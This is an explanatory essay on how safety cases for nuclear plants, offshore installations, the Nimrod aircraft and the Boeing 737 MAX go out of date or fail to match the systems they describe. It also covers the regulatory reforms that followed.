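UK operators must tell ONR when safety analysis or quality checks show that a plant has fewer layers of protection than they thought. They filed 60 such reports in 2024/25, compared with a three-year average of 26. ONR attributes the increase to continuing reviews of safety cases for the operating reactors, in which newer methods of analysis show that some older arguments do not meet modern standards. It classed the reported problems as minor and took the increase as a sign of healthy periodic review.

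That explanation is plausible, since closer searching also increased the number of US event reports after Millstone. But the UK reports may concern a different problem. A safety case can describe a plant accurately and still need work because engineers now expect a more demanding analysis. The total also leaves out any weaknesses the reviews missed, and ONR has found one major review inadequate.

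Some safety cases depend on regular measurement because the plant is changing in ways that nobody can prevent. The graphite bricks in the cores of EDF's advanced gas-cooled reactors crack as they age. The safety cases for Heysham 2 and Torness contain forecasts of the cracking, and inspections test those forecasts. Recent results were at the upper end of what EDF expected. ONR concluded that the forecasts were accurate enough to justify continued operation with appropriate safety margins. The results still matter because they suggest that cracking is reducing the margin faster than the central forecast implied.

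Changes outside a site are easier to overlook. Between 2023 and 2025 ONR examined whether operators' safety cases took account of recent climate projections. It asked 14 operators to assess their arrangements at 32 sites, then carried out five inspections. It found no fundamental problem with present safety, but said operators would have to strengthen their facilities against climate change in the medium and long term.

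An exercise like this can reveal the warming river in the pump example years before the next periodic review, but only if the regulator thinks of the right question. ONR asked about the climate because scientists had warned that it might be changing faster than expected. Perhaps nobody is asking about a slower or less publicised change.

### The complaint that safety cases are too long

The Prime Minister commissioned an independent Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, to find ways to build nuclear projects faster. Its final report, *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025), appeared in November 2025 and contained 47 recommendations. According to a later ONR article, reproduced in nuclear-news' *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), the central finding was that regulation involved more process than the risks justified, safety cases had become longer and more complicated,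 and regulators sometimes duplicated one another's work.

The government accepted all 47 recommendations in March 2026. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that the Centre for British Progress, a think tank, found significant progress on only 10 of them. Some promised clarifications, including on definitions of risk, were more than 90 days late. That delay could affect safety cases, because an operator that does not know how much risk is tolerable has a reason to keep adding analysis.

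ONR has largely accepted the criticism. In its corporate plan for 2026/27, it promises to be less risk-averse and less bureaucratic. It has also issued a policy emphasising that the law does not prescribe "relevant good practice", the established standards inspectors use to judge whether an operator has done enough. In principle this should make it easier for an operator to justify a different approach, though much will depend on how individual inspectors respond.

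ONR is also revising the principles that inspectors use to assess safety cases. It consulted on the revision from 27 July to 18 September 2026 and expected to publish the final version in December, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026). But the principles already stated that the process for producing safety cases should be proportionate to the hazard. If safety cases still grew too long, the fault probably lies at least partly in how operators and inspectors applied the principles, which new wording alone may not change.

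Much of the reform is aimed at new projects. In September 2026 ONR and the Environment Agency told ministers how they would speed up the licensing of new technologies and construction, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026). ONR has also removed some requirements at existing sites. In 2024/25 it withdrew 98 specifications and approvals that it had imposed on old Magnox power stations now being dismantled, and said this would save the operator and itself time and money.

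Shorter safety cases could be easier to keep current. When a pump changes, somebody must find and correct every description of it, so repeated descriptions add work. Specialists who spent less time on low-hazard plant would also have more time for the rest. But operators could also shorten a safety case by leaving out its assumptions, and an engineer who later had to fit a different seal would then not find the maximum river temperature in it.

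## The five-yearly review of offshore safety cases in the UK

Until April 2006, UK offshore operators had to submit a new safety case for each installation every three years. New regulations then required them to review each safety case at least every five years instead, partly so that inspectors could spend less time reading documents and more time on platforms. Inspectors have since found plant that does not match its drawings, but their published results do not show how many safety cases are out of date.

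### From Piper Alpha to a lifetime safety case

In 1988 a leak of oil and gas on the Piper Alpha platform in the North Sea led to explosions and a fire that killed 167 men. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, recommended that every operator prepare a safety case and submit it to the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. Regulations in 1992 made this a requirement and made it an offence to run an installation without an accepted safety case. They also set general goals instead of detailed rules, so each operator had to show how it would control its hazards.

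HSE's *The Offshore Installations (Safety Case) Regulations 2005 (SI 2005/3117) Post Implementation Review* (2020) estimates that a production platform might have made 16 submissions over a 25-year life under the 1992 system. The 2005 regulations cut this to about six by introducing a single safety case for the installation's whole life. Six of the ten submissions saved were three-yearly updates, and the other four were safety cases for a new design or for joint work with another installation, which were no longer required. These figures are illustrative. They describe a typical platform and depend on assumptions about how often its owner modifies it.

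HSE also wanted to move a significant share of its staff time from assessing safety cases to inspection. It argued that more inspection time on site would help to prevent a culture of "paper safety". The reasoning is sound, since an inspector on the platform can see faults, such as the wrong seal on a pump, that an assessor at a desk cannot. But when HSE concluded in 2020 that the change had worked, it gave no figures for how much staff time it had moved.

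HSE's *Offshore Statistics & Regulatory Activity Report 2021* (2022) shows that assessments of safety case submissions fell from 132 in 2017 to 57 in 2021, while offshore inspections fell from 141 to 114. These figures do not show a simple shift from assessing safety cases to inspecting installations. The pandemic may explain some of the drop in inspections, and the counts do not show how long each inspection lasted.

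For its 2020 review, HSE also surveyed people in the industry. Twenty of 21 respondents from operators and trade bodies agreed that a safety case is the most effective way to control major accident hazards, as did 12 of 14 safety representatives and 13 of 14 HSE inspectors. The respondents worked in the system they were judging, and the question did not cover whether their own safety cases were up to date. The one person who disagreed said that the whole management system controls the hazards, "not just one safety case that few people read". HSE gave this comment little weight because nobody else made a similar one. It deserves more, because errors in a safety case are less likely to be noticed when few people read it.

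### Material changes

After the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010, killing 11 workers, the European Union adopted a directive based largely on the British system. Britain put it into effect through the current rules, *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015*, which kept the lifetime safety case and the five-yearly review.

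The operator of a production platform must send its safety case to the regulator at least six months before starting up, and cannot start until the regulator accepts it. From then on, the operator must revise the case "when appropriate". A revision that makes a "material change" to the case must normally reach the regulator three months in advance, and has no effect until the regulator accepts it.

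The 2015 regulations give only a few examples of what counts as a material change. They include moving a production platform to a new location but exclude drilling or altering a well, which the operator must notify to the regulator separately. For most other changes, the operator decides whether the change is material, and therefore whether it gets an outside check, as with the classification of modifications at nuclear sites.

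The safety case should not lag behind a material change. HSE's *The offshore installations (safety case) regulations 2005*, enforcement guidance written for the earlier rules, explains that an operator may begin work on a major modification before HSE accepts the revised case but may not bring the modified plant into use. There is no such deadline for updating the case after a smaller change.

HSE accepts a safety case without checking that it matches the platform. According to the same guidance, HSE relies on the information in the case and any clarifications from the operator, and "no verification is involved". When there is a material change, HSE assesses only the parts of the case that cover it, as HSE's *Thorough Reviews* explains. It may therefore assess the complete document once, before the platform starts up, and see only parts of it over the next 25 years. If a modification undermines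 an assumption in a chapter that the operator did not revise, the assessor could easily miss it.

If the regulator learns of a problem, it can direct the operator to revise the safety case. If it does not accept the revision, it can suspend the safety case, and the installation must then stop operating.

### What a thorough review examines

The five-year period starts when the regulator first accepts the safety case or from the last thorough review. A material change does not restart the period, so an operator who modifies a platform every few years cannot keep postponing the review.

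The Offshore Major Accident Regulator, which HSE runs jointly with the government's offshore environmental regulator, expects reviewers to re-examine basic assumptions, including how many people are on board, how much oil and gas the equipment holds and, on a floating installation, the weight and centre of gravity.

Small additions of weight can add up, as the small rises in water temperature did in the pump example. Suppose a floating platform can safely carry another 120 tonnes, and over five years its operator makes six modifications that each add 25 tonnes. Each uses about a fifth of the margin, so none may seem material, but together they exceed it by 30 tonnes. The regulator suggests that reviewers examine all changes from the past five years, including those too small to need acceptance. Reviewers who did this would find the excess weight in this example, but they would miss it if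 the same six modifications were spread over 15 years, unless each review had corrected the figure for the remaining margin.

Reviewers should also look for effects on equipment that nobody modified. If a crew closes off a walkway, for example, people may no longer be able to reach the lifeboats by the route in the safety case. A new type of gas detector may change the smallest leak the system can detect.

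Reviewers need measurements such as corrosion rates and valve test results to assess ageing. The regulator also wants them to look at temporary repairs with no date for a permanent one, and at safety devices that staff have overridden for long periods. These arrangements may begin with a proper risk assessment and a plan to end them, but last until they become normal practice on the platform. Conditions underground can also change, and some wells begin to produce more hydrogen sulphide, a poisonous gas that can also damage pipework.

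Finally, reviewers compare the installation with current standards and with lessons from recent accidents elsewhere. The operator's summary must list the new standards and knowledge the reviewers considered and explain what effect each had. This makes it harder for an operator to claim that it has taken account of a new standard without analysing it.

The regulator recommends that at least the leader of the review be independent of the staff who normally maintain the safety case, because those staff may be slow to question their own assumptions. The operator must also consult the safety representatives, who work on the installation and may know about undocumented shortcuts.

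### Two limits on the review

Operators have a continuing duty to keep the safety case accurate, in addition to the thorough review, and their own management systems should prompt the updates. If an operator saved up small corrections for the next review, its engineers would be working until then from a document they knew to be wrong.

The regulator does not assess or accept thorough reviews. The operator sends a summary within 28 days of finishing the review, and the regulator acknowledges it and considers whether to inspect. A poor summary may lead to an inspection. HSE is most likely to order an extra review if it suspects that the safety case does not reflect the true situation on the installation.

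However, the operator writes the summary about its own work, and a team that missed an error will not report it. HSE lost a regular opportunity to read the whole case when it gave up the three-yearly resubmissions. Inspections can make up for that only if inspectors use some of them to compare safety cases with platforms.

### What the inspection scores measure

HSE publishes its inspection results every year. In July 2026, the latest figures listed on its *Offshore statistics* page were for 2024. *Nearly One-Third of Offshore Safety Checks Fail to Meet Standards* (Moore, 2025), written for a training company, summarises them. The table compares the 2024 figures with those for 2021.

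| | 2021 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspections | 114 | 125 |
| Installations inspected | 112 | 102 |
| Scores awarded | 332 | 477 |
| Scores of poor or worse | 26% | 30% |
| Failures to comply with the law | 752 | 616 |
| Improvement notices | 28 | 21 |
| Prohibition notices | 0 | 2 |

In 2020 about 34% of scores were poor or worse, so there is no steady trend. The scores also reflect HSE's focus on weaker operators.

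None of these figures measures whether safety cases are up to date. In 2021 inspectors scored 18 topics, including maintenance, evacuation and well control, but not whether safety cases were current. The regulator has a scale for scoring an operator's thorough reviews, but those reviews were not among the published topics either.

Even the more relevant topics cover several subjects. HSE's *Inspection of Loss of Containment (LOC)*, the guide for inspecting how operators prevent leaks, has separate appendices on subjects including plant design, pressure relief, isolation of equipment and management of change. A platform could score poorly because of its relief valves even if its operator controls modifications well.

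HSE also sorts the individual failures by type. Maintenance was the largest group in 2021, with 141 of the 752. It was also the largest in 2022, when inspectors found 1,083 failures, according to Energy Voice. Management of change accounted for only 18 in 2021, or 2.4%. This category is the most closely related to whether safety cases are up to date, but its count is a poor estimate of how many are not. An operator may break its procedure for approving changes and still have an accurate safety case, and inspectors may record an inaccurate drawing under plant design or operating procedures.

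One way to separate the two kinds of finding is by remedy. If a safety case specifies a yearly valve test and the crew has skipped it, the crew should test the valve. Rewriting the case to allow less testing would make matters worse. If engineers have replaced the valve with a different model, the new valve may be fine, and the safety case needs correcting. Most of the published failures seem to need the first remedy.

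### The 2019 inspection letters

When an inspection finds poor performance, HSE writes to tell the operator what it must put right. These letters contain much more detail than the annual statistics. The consultancy Salus Technical obtained 147 letters from 2019 through a freedom of information request, which it describes in *Leading Change in Safety*. The 147 letters went to 56 operators and owners and recorded 1,062 failures, the same number that HSE reported for the whole year.

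Jamieson and Yasinskiy (2023), in *Revealing weak signals of potential Major Accidents in the North Sea*, counted how often the letters cited different regulations. The letters cited regulations on fire, explosion and emergency response more than 260 times and the safety case regulations just over 50 times, the latter equivalent to about 5% of the failures. That figure is too broad to measure how often safety cases were out of date, because the safety case regulations also cover matters such as independent checks of safety equipment and company policies on preventing accidents.

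They describe several recurring problems. Some operators had not followed their procedures for managing change after changing hardware or software, and staff had developed their own rules and workarounds. Some had listed the tasks most important to safety too early in the installation's life. Others had not assessed the risks of deteriorated safety equipment, although their own procedures required it. In each case, the operator could have been relying on a safety argument that no longer matched the platform.

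Jamieson and Yasinskiy do not say how many letters raised each problem, and Salus sells training and software for managing these risks. Still, the findings come from HSE's inspectors and show that an operator can have a procedure for managing change that its staff do not use.

### Enforcement notices

Enforcement notices are an even weaker guide to whether safety cases are kept current. HSE's annual figures separate improvement notices from prohibition notices but don't sort them by subject, and a notice under the safety case regulations may have nothing to do with an outdated case. *Enforcement Notice No. 33/2019* (2019), for example, concerned Petrofac's work on the drilling rig Transocean Leader. Petrofac had failed to carry out its policy on preventing major accidents or to monitor whether the policy worked.

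Under the guidance for the 2005 regulations, inspectors were also to take enforcement action only over significant departures from a safety case, not over oversights or details that posed no serious risk. This is a sensible use of inspectors' time, but it means that a small number of enforcement notices would not be evidence that safety cases were accurate.

### Drawings that do not match the plant

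The clearest recent evidence of a mismatch comes from HSE's work on isolation, which means closing off and draining a section of pipework so that people can work on it safely. Failed isolations are one of the main causes of oil and gas leaks on UK installations. HSE's *Offshore process isolation failures present major accident hazard risk* (2025) reports that inspectors and investigators found piping diagrams that did not match the plant, which led operators to design isolations incorrectly.

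An HSE specialist blamed isolation failures mainly on people not following procedures. But a crew that follows every step can still leave a pipe under pressure if the diagram omits a connection. HSE also found that electronic systems encouraged staff to copy old risk assessments, much as developers copied old impact analysis forms at the software company that Thiborg-Ericson studied.

HSE did not say how many diagrams were wrong or how many leaks they had caused. Operators reported 92 oil and gas leaks in 2024 (Majid, *HSE highlights 'inadequate' offshore isolation practices*), but that total includes leaks of every kind. A safety case may still be correct when a diagram is wrong, because it may not depend on the missing detail.

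However, the regulator suggests that reviewers use these diagrams, among other documents, in a thorough review. If nobody checks the diagrams against the plant, one that omits a pipe may lead reviewers to underestimate how much gas could escape in a fire.

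## The Nimrod aircraft and its 2005 safety case

Regulations first required safety cases for UK military aircraft in September 2002, ten years after requiring them offshore. By then the Nimrod, a reconnaissance aircraft flown by the Royal Air Force (RAF), had been in service for almost 33 years. Its manufacturer and the Ministry of Defence (MOD) completed a safety case for it in 2005. On 2 September 2006 one of the aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people on board. The safety case had listed the hazard behind the fire, but nobody had analysed it properly.

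The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, an aviation barrister, to examine the wider causes. His report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), traced the fire to design changes made over 20 years and criticised how the MOD as a whole used safety cases.

### Three changes to the aircraft

Hawker Siddeley developed the Nimrod from the Comet airliner and, in about 1969, fitted it with a cross-feed duct, a pipe that carried hot compressed air from one engine to start another. Part of the duct ran through the No. 7 tank dry bay, a compartment near where the wing joins the fuselage. The bay also contained fuel pipes and couplings. The duct could reach about 400 °C, and its insulation had gaps.

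In about 1979 British Aerospace, Hawker Siddeley's successor, added a cooling pack that ran on air from the duct. *Nimrod crash in Afghanistan Tech/Info/Discussion (NOT condolences)*, a thread on the pilots' forum PPRuNe, explains that the duct had to be full of hot air whenever the pack was running. The duct, which crews had needed mainly for starting engines, could now stay hot for much of a flight.

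The third change, air-to-air refuelling, introduced another way for fuel to escape. The RAF had its Nimrods refitted for this in 1982, for service in the Falklands, according to the Society of Petroleum Engineers. British Aerospace fitted a permanent version in about 1989. During refuelling, a pressure-release device could let fuel overflow from the main tank and run back, inside the fuselage or along its skin, towards the dry bay.

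Separate assessments could easily have missed the danger. An engineer who assessed the cooling pack in 1979 would have concentrated on the pack and could have regarded the duct as proven after ten years of service. An engineer who assessed the refuelling system in 1989 would have looked at tanks, valves and pumps, because the duct was not part of the change. Finding the hazard required considering everything in the dry bay together, whichever modification had put it there or made it hotter. This account is partly a reconstruction because, according to the PPRuNe thread, some records of the original design approvals are missing.

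The Review, however, called each of the three changes a design flaw in its own right. The duct was already too close to the fuel system in 1969, and the later changes made a poor layout more dangerous.

FlightGlobal reports that flight tests of the Nimrod AEW3, a radar version that the government later cancelled, identified the risk in the mid-1980s. Nobody corrected the MR2, the version that XV230 belonged to, and the RAF later called this "particularly disturbing". An up-to-date safety case for the MR2 would have been an obvious place to record the test engineers' finding, and British Aerospace might then have seen it before fitting the permanent refuelling system.

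### The fire on XV230

In November 2004 the duct that fed the cooling pack burst on another Nimrod, XV227. The flight safety report noted that no system would warn the crew of a hot-air leak from that duct (quoted by Distant Voice and Softie, 2008, in *Nimrod Information*, another PPRuNe thread). Haddon-Cave wrote that the incident should have been a "wake up call" (*Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, a published extract from the Review).

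An intact duct was hot enough to ignite fuel, so a burst duct probably did not destroy XV230. But anyone who had followed up the earlier incident by examining what the hot-air system could damage would have had good reason to look inside the dry bay. The MOD had not yet finished the safety case and could still have included the findings.

On the day of the accident, XV230 took on 22,000 lb (about 10 tonnes) of fuel from a tanker. About 90 seconds later the crew received warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke beneath the floor. They began emergency drills at once and turned towards Kandahar airfield. The aircraft exploded about six minutes after the first warning, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230* (2025). The crew could not have put the fire out, because they could not reach that part of the aircraft and it had no automatic fire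 suppression.

Fighting in the area kept the RAF's Board of Inquiry away from the crash site, and most of the wreckage soon disappeared. The Board worked from a flight recorder, a damaged mission tape, photographs and witness accounts. It concluded that escaped fuel had probably reached the hot duct through a gap between two types of insulation. The fuel came either from an overflow during refuelling or from a leaking coupling. Haddon-Cave later received new evidence that made an overflow the more likely source.

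After the crash, the RAF limited how much fuel crews could take into the main tank and stopped them using the hot-air pipe to the cooling pack. After another Nimrod leaked fuel in flight in November 2007, it suspended air-to-air refuelling altogether. These restrictions removed most of what the aircraft had gained from the changes of 1979 and 1989.

### How the safety case was written

BAE Systems, British Aerospace's successor, carried out the first two phases of the safety case. The MOD's Nimrod project team, which managed support for the aircraft, carried out the third. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. The work took four years and cost £400,000, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, an article by an aviation safety consultancy.

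BAE handed over its work in 2004 with 40% of the hazards marked "Open" and 30% marked "Unclassified"; some were marked both. Many of the open hazards had only a vague recommendation for further work. The Review found that BAE had deliberately not told the MOD how many hazards were still open and had given the impression that the task was complete.

Hazard H73, a fire caused by the cross-feed duct, was open and unclassified. The project team later classified the remaining hazards by severity and rated H73 "Tolerable". Haddon-Cave called the basis for these decisions "manifestly inadequate, flawed and unrealistic". The Board of Inquiry had already criticised the team's assessment of this threat as overly optimistic.

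There were supposed to be several checks on BAE's work, so each organisation could assume that another had examined the details. The project team was meant to check the work but did not read the reports carefully, and it had put a fairly junior person in charge of managing the project. QinetiQ approved the work without reading any of the reports. Haddon-Cave (2017) added in a speech to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, that the formal handover took place during a PowerPoint presentation on a warm afternoon.

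Nobody at RAF Kinloss, the aircraft's main base, helped to write the safety case, and very few people there knew it existed. Its engineers repaired the fuel leaks and could have told the authors how often leaks occurred and how hard the dry bay was to inspect.

The project team was also under great pressure. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)*, a chapter of the Review, describes how the MOD's logistics organisation had to cut its costs by 20% in five years while it reorganised repeatedly and supported wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. An internal airworthiness review had warned in 1998 about the conflict between shrinking resources and rising demands on the Nimrod fleet. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

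### Thirty years of safe flying

The Review found that the people involved widely assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they saw the safety case as paperwork to confirm this. Someone who expects an aircraft to be safe has little reason to worry about an open hazard, and may class it as tolerable because it has not yet caused an accident.

A long service record is evidence of an aircraft's safety, but only in the configuration in which it flew. XV230 entered service in October 1969, but its permanent refuelling system dated from about 1989, so by 2005 only about 16 of its 36 years of service had been in its current form. The RAF had also used its Nimrods much more heavily since the late 1990s. After a major modification, engineers should ask how much of the earlier record still applies.

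The record also included warnings in the form of fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s, but these caused no alarm and people came to accept them as normal. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction (1998-2006)* says that managers did not track the trend in leaks. A fleet can have many leaks without a fire if the fuel happens not to reach a hot surface, so the absence of fires was little evidence of what would happen when it did.

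### A recent document that did not match the aircraft

XV230's safety case was only about a year old when the aircraft exploded. BAE and the MOD had written the case after all three modifications, so a check of its date would have raised no concern. A five-yearly review like the one offshore operators carry out would not yet have been due.

The Nimrod safety case had never described the aircraft correctly, so strictly speaking it had not gone out of date. The date on a safety case shows when somebody last worked on it, but the document is current only if they compared it with the system as it is now. Haddon-Cave found that people writing safety cases for old military aircraft often relied on design documents from decades earlier and described the aircraft as designed, ignoring deterioration and maintenance problems.

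The share of hazards still open would have been a better warning than the date, because anyone who learned in 2004 that 40% were open would have known the work was unfinished. But that figure could also be misleading once the project team began classing the remaining hazards as tolerable, since it would fall without the aircraft becoming any safer. The surest test was to look inside the dry bay with someone who maintained the aircraft and ask what would happen if fuel leaked there.

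### Disagreement about the causes

BAE responded to the Review by saying that the cause of the accident "will never finally be determined" (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*). The MOD had acknowledged in 2007 that the Board of Inquiry could not identify the cause with absolute certainty (wired-gov, 2007).

The main uncertainty is where the fuel came from. Haddon-Cave thought the coroner's finding on this did not fit the evidence. He also rejected the coroner's recommendation to ground the fleet until certain repairs were complete, which he said rested on a misunderstanding of the legal test for acceptable risk. The source of the fuel makes little difference to the criticism of the safety case. The Board and the Review agreed that the duct had ignited the fuel in the dry bay, so H73 needed proper analysis whether the fuel came from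 a coupling or an overflow.

The Review traced the decline in the MOD's management of airworthiness to defence cuts that began in 1998. *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, an unsigned web page, instead blames a policy that the RAF's supply organisation developed in 1987, and accuses Haddon-Cave of disregarding evidence about it. It also argues that regulations already required continuous work on a Nimrod safety case, so the project team's leader should have inherited that work instead of having to commission it.

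If that is right, the MOD stopped maintaining its safety evidence years before BAE tried to reconstruct it, and this partly caused the failures of 2001–2005. The page gives too little evidence to settle this. The duct and the cooling pack came before both dates, so neither date can explain them, but the 1987 policy could have affected how engineers assessed the permanent refuelling system.

Some doubts about the Review concern its status, because it had no statutory powers, worked in Ministry of Defence (MOD) offices and borrowed some MOD staff. Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance* in the London Review of Books, thought that its conclusions and its naming of the people responsible left no doubt about its independence. The MOD apologised for its mistakes on the day the Review appeared.

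Haddon-Cave was probably too confident when he wrote that proper skill and care in preparing the safety case would have avoided the accident. Careful work would very likely have found the fire risk, since it was already listed. But the AEW3 flight tests had found it about 20 years earlier, and nobody had fixed the MR2. A good safety case would have made the risk harder to ignore, but the MOD would still have had to spend money on an old aircraft that it expected to replace soon.

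### Safety cases as paperwork

The Review listed 12 faults that it found in a significant proportion of MOD safety cases. The documents were often long, obscure and repetitive, and gave trivial hazards as much attention as catastrophic ones. Project teams routinely hired consultants to write them who might never have seen the aircraft, and who set out to show that it was safe instead of looking for ways it might not be. Auditors tended to check how the document was produced rather than its contents. The finished safety case often sat on a shelf where the people who flew and repaired the aircraft could not easily consult it.

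Haddon-Cave pointed out that Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash had heard similar complaints. A former railway inspector told Cullen that auditors tended to "chase paper trails" when they should have been checking what happened on the ground. Because the same faults appeared in an industry with different equipment and a different regulator, they are less likely to have come only from the MOD's cuts and reorganisations.

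Haddon-Cave also warned about diagrams of safety arguments, like those that Kelly and McDermid use to trace the effects of a change. The diagram starts from the claim that the system is safe, so the people drawing it may look only for evidence that supports the claim. It can also become too large for anyone to follow, and he had seen some that were yards long. A diagram can show that a fuel pipe runs beside a hot duct only if somebody has checked.

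Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, which he called "invaluable" if people used them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases" and having the regulator and the armed forces write them instead of contractors, with a major role for front-line staff. He said each case should be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and "document-lite".

The project team and QinetiQ might have read a shorter Nimrod safety case that put the largest fire hazard on its first page. But the safety case also failed because it contained too little analysis, and shortening it would not have closed the open hazards.

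Wilkinson, reviewing a critical paper on safety cases by the researcher Nancy Leveson, objected that it gave Nimrod much more space than the research that found benefits. He agreed that there was little rigorous evidence about whether safety cases work, because it is hard to show that one has prevented an accident. His objection is a fair argument against judging safety cases in general by one failure, but it does not weaken the narrower finding that a completed safety case can leave its main hazard unexamined.

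### The military rules since 2010

The MOD set up an independent regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA), in April 2010, and the MAA published its rules in August 2011. Haddon-Cave (2013) said in a speech to the offshore industry, *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety*, that the government had accepted almost all of his 84 recommendations. However, the MAA's present rule on safety cases, *RA 1205*, departs from some of them.

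| Subject | Haddon-Cave's recommendation | RA 1205 |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Risk case | Air system safety case |
| Owner | The regulator | The senior official in charge of the project, then the person responsible for operating the aircraft |
| Front-line staff | A major role in writing and maintaining the case | Operators and maintainers should influence the safety requirements and the description of how the aircraft will be used |
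| Length | Succinct, with few documents | One report should summarise the case and refer to most of the evidence without copying it |
| Updating | Maintenance throughout the aircraft's life | Review at least every 12 months and after certain changes |

The Military Aviation Authority's (MAA's) choice of who should own safety cases seems better than the Review's. A regulator that owned every safety case would have to judge its own work, and Haddon-Cave himself wanted regulation to be independent. The MAA's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases (MASSC)* also argues that operators should manage the risks because they understand the system.

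Several events that should now trigger a safety case review occurred during the Nimrod's life. They include changes to an aircraft's design, its use by the forces and its planned retirement date, which the MOD repeatedly postponed for the Nimrod. The burst duct on XV227 would probably have qualified as a significant concern about continuing airworthiness, which should also trigger a review. The safety case must deal explicitly with higher-risk activities, and the MAA's examples include air-to-air refuelling.

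For modifications, RA 1205 refers to RA 5305 on design changes in service and RA 5820 on changes to the certified design. The changes that should prompt a review are mainly those RA 5820 defines as major. The Nimrod's cooling pack and refuelling system would almost certainly be major changes today. A series of minor changes might prompt no review, so the annual review has to identify their combined effect. The owner also decides, after consulting others, whether a change requires a review, much as offshore operators do.

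The annual review is far more frequent than reviews offshore or at nuclear sites, but its independence is limited. Under changes the Military Aviation Authority made in 2022, a safety case needs independent assurance before the aircraft enters service. After that, the safety case's owner provides the annual assurance at a meeting he or she chairs. Owners have strong reasons to want accurate information because they are responsible for the risk to their crews, but they may also share their colleagues' belief that a familiar aircraft is safe.

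### What defence bodies have reported since

In 2012, outside auditors examined how the MAA was carrying out the Review's recommendations. They returned in November 2014 to see how it had responded to their own advice, according to the MAA External Audit Panel's *Military Aviation Authority (MAA) external audit panel (MEAP) report 2014*.

Later audits by the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) found continuing problems. *Implementation of improved Air System Safety Case Regulation* (MAA, 2019) reported that the process for developing and using a robust safety case was still poorly defined and understood, especially when the MOD was buying new aircraft. Safety cases could also remain focused on equipment and controlled by the team that supported it. Such a team had managed the Nimrod safety case without involving Kinloss, so ten years after the Review one of its central criticisms still applied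 to some programmes, though the MAA did not say how many.

The same article warned about the "apologetic" safety case, which is written after the design is complete and makes the best argument it can from whatever evidence exists. The MAA rewrote RA 1205 so that work on the argument starts when the MOD first considers a new aircraft. This should help new aircraft more than old ones, because the argument for an aircraft designed decades ago still has to start from a finished design. Haddon-Cave agreed with academics at York that trying to recreate the original safety case was counterproductive. They recommended concentrating on present hazards and on where controls were inadequate.

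Problems with ageing aircraft also continued. In November 2016 the MOD effectively grounded its six Sentry radar aircraft after an inspection found serious faults in their wiring and cabin conditioning systems. Aerossurance, a consultancy, reports that a 2017 seminar discussed the Sentry's continued use of a type of insulation that had spread a fatal airliner fire in 1998. It questioned how much had improved since 2006, but praised the response of the official newly responsible for the aircraft's airworthiness. The inspection found the faults before anyone was killed, but it is unclear from the account whether the safety case had identified them.

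In 2025 the Military Aviation Authority circulated a draft rule under which organisations need to use safety data routinely to check whether the claims in a safety case remain true. This would address one of the clearest gaps in the Nimrod's management. If the project team had compared the number of fuel leaks each year with what the safety case assumed, it could have questioned the assumption without waiting for a modification or an annual review.

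The Review found that repeated reorganisation before 2006 had left responsibilities for air safety confused. Reorganisation has continued, and in January 2025 the MOD's equipment organisation began a two-year trial of a new structure. The Military Aviation Authority's *Defence Equipment and Support (DE&S) new Operating Model trial* (2025) covers how the trial fits with the rules on who holds those responsibilities.

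The NAD Group's *Remembering Nimrod XV230* (2026), published on the twentieth anniversary of the accident, describes independent scrutiny and professional challenge as embedded in the daily work of the organisation that supplies the armed forces' equipment, but a commemorative article is weak evidence of that. It also quotes Stephen Wilcock, the organisation's engineering director, who said the organisation faced "significant resource challenges" and must not let them distract it from safety. The 1998 airworthiness review gave much the same warning about the Nimrod fleet.

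## The Boeing 737 MAX and a safety assessment overtaken by design changes

Boeing assessed the safety of the 737 MAX while its engineers were still changing the design. In March 2016 it allowed one piece of flight control software to move the horizontal tail more than four times as far as originally planned, but did not update the formal safety assessment to match. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft a year later. The software played a central part in the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 on 29 October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, which killed all 346 people on board.

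After the second crash, the FAA asked specialists from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to examine the certification. They reported their findings in the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The Department of Transportation's inspector general compiled a timeline (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). Democratic staff of the House Transportation Committee collected about 600,000 pages of records for the committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020). The investigators agree on what Boeing changed but differ on which documents it updated.

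### Certifying a modified airliner

A new airliner must meet the latest safety regulations, but a modified version of an approved airliner comes under the changed product rule. This rule requires the changed parts, and any parts the change affects, to meet the regulations in force when the manufacturer applies for approval. The other parts can keep their old approval. A changed part may also meet an older regulation if the change is not significant, or if the newer regulation would add little safety or be impractical to follow.

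The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its 12th derivative. Some of the regulations the MAX had to meet dated from 1967, while others came into force after Boeing applied in 2012. Allowing older regulations for unchanged parts saves manufacturers from proving again that a door or wheel is safe, and leaves their engineers more time for the new parts.

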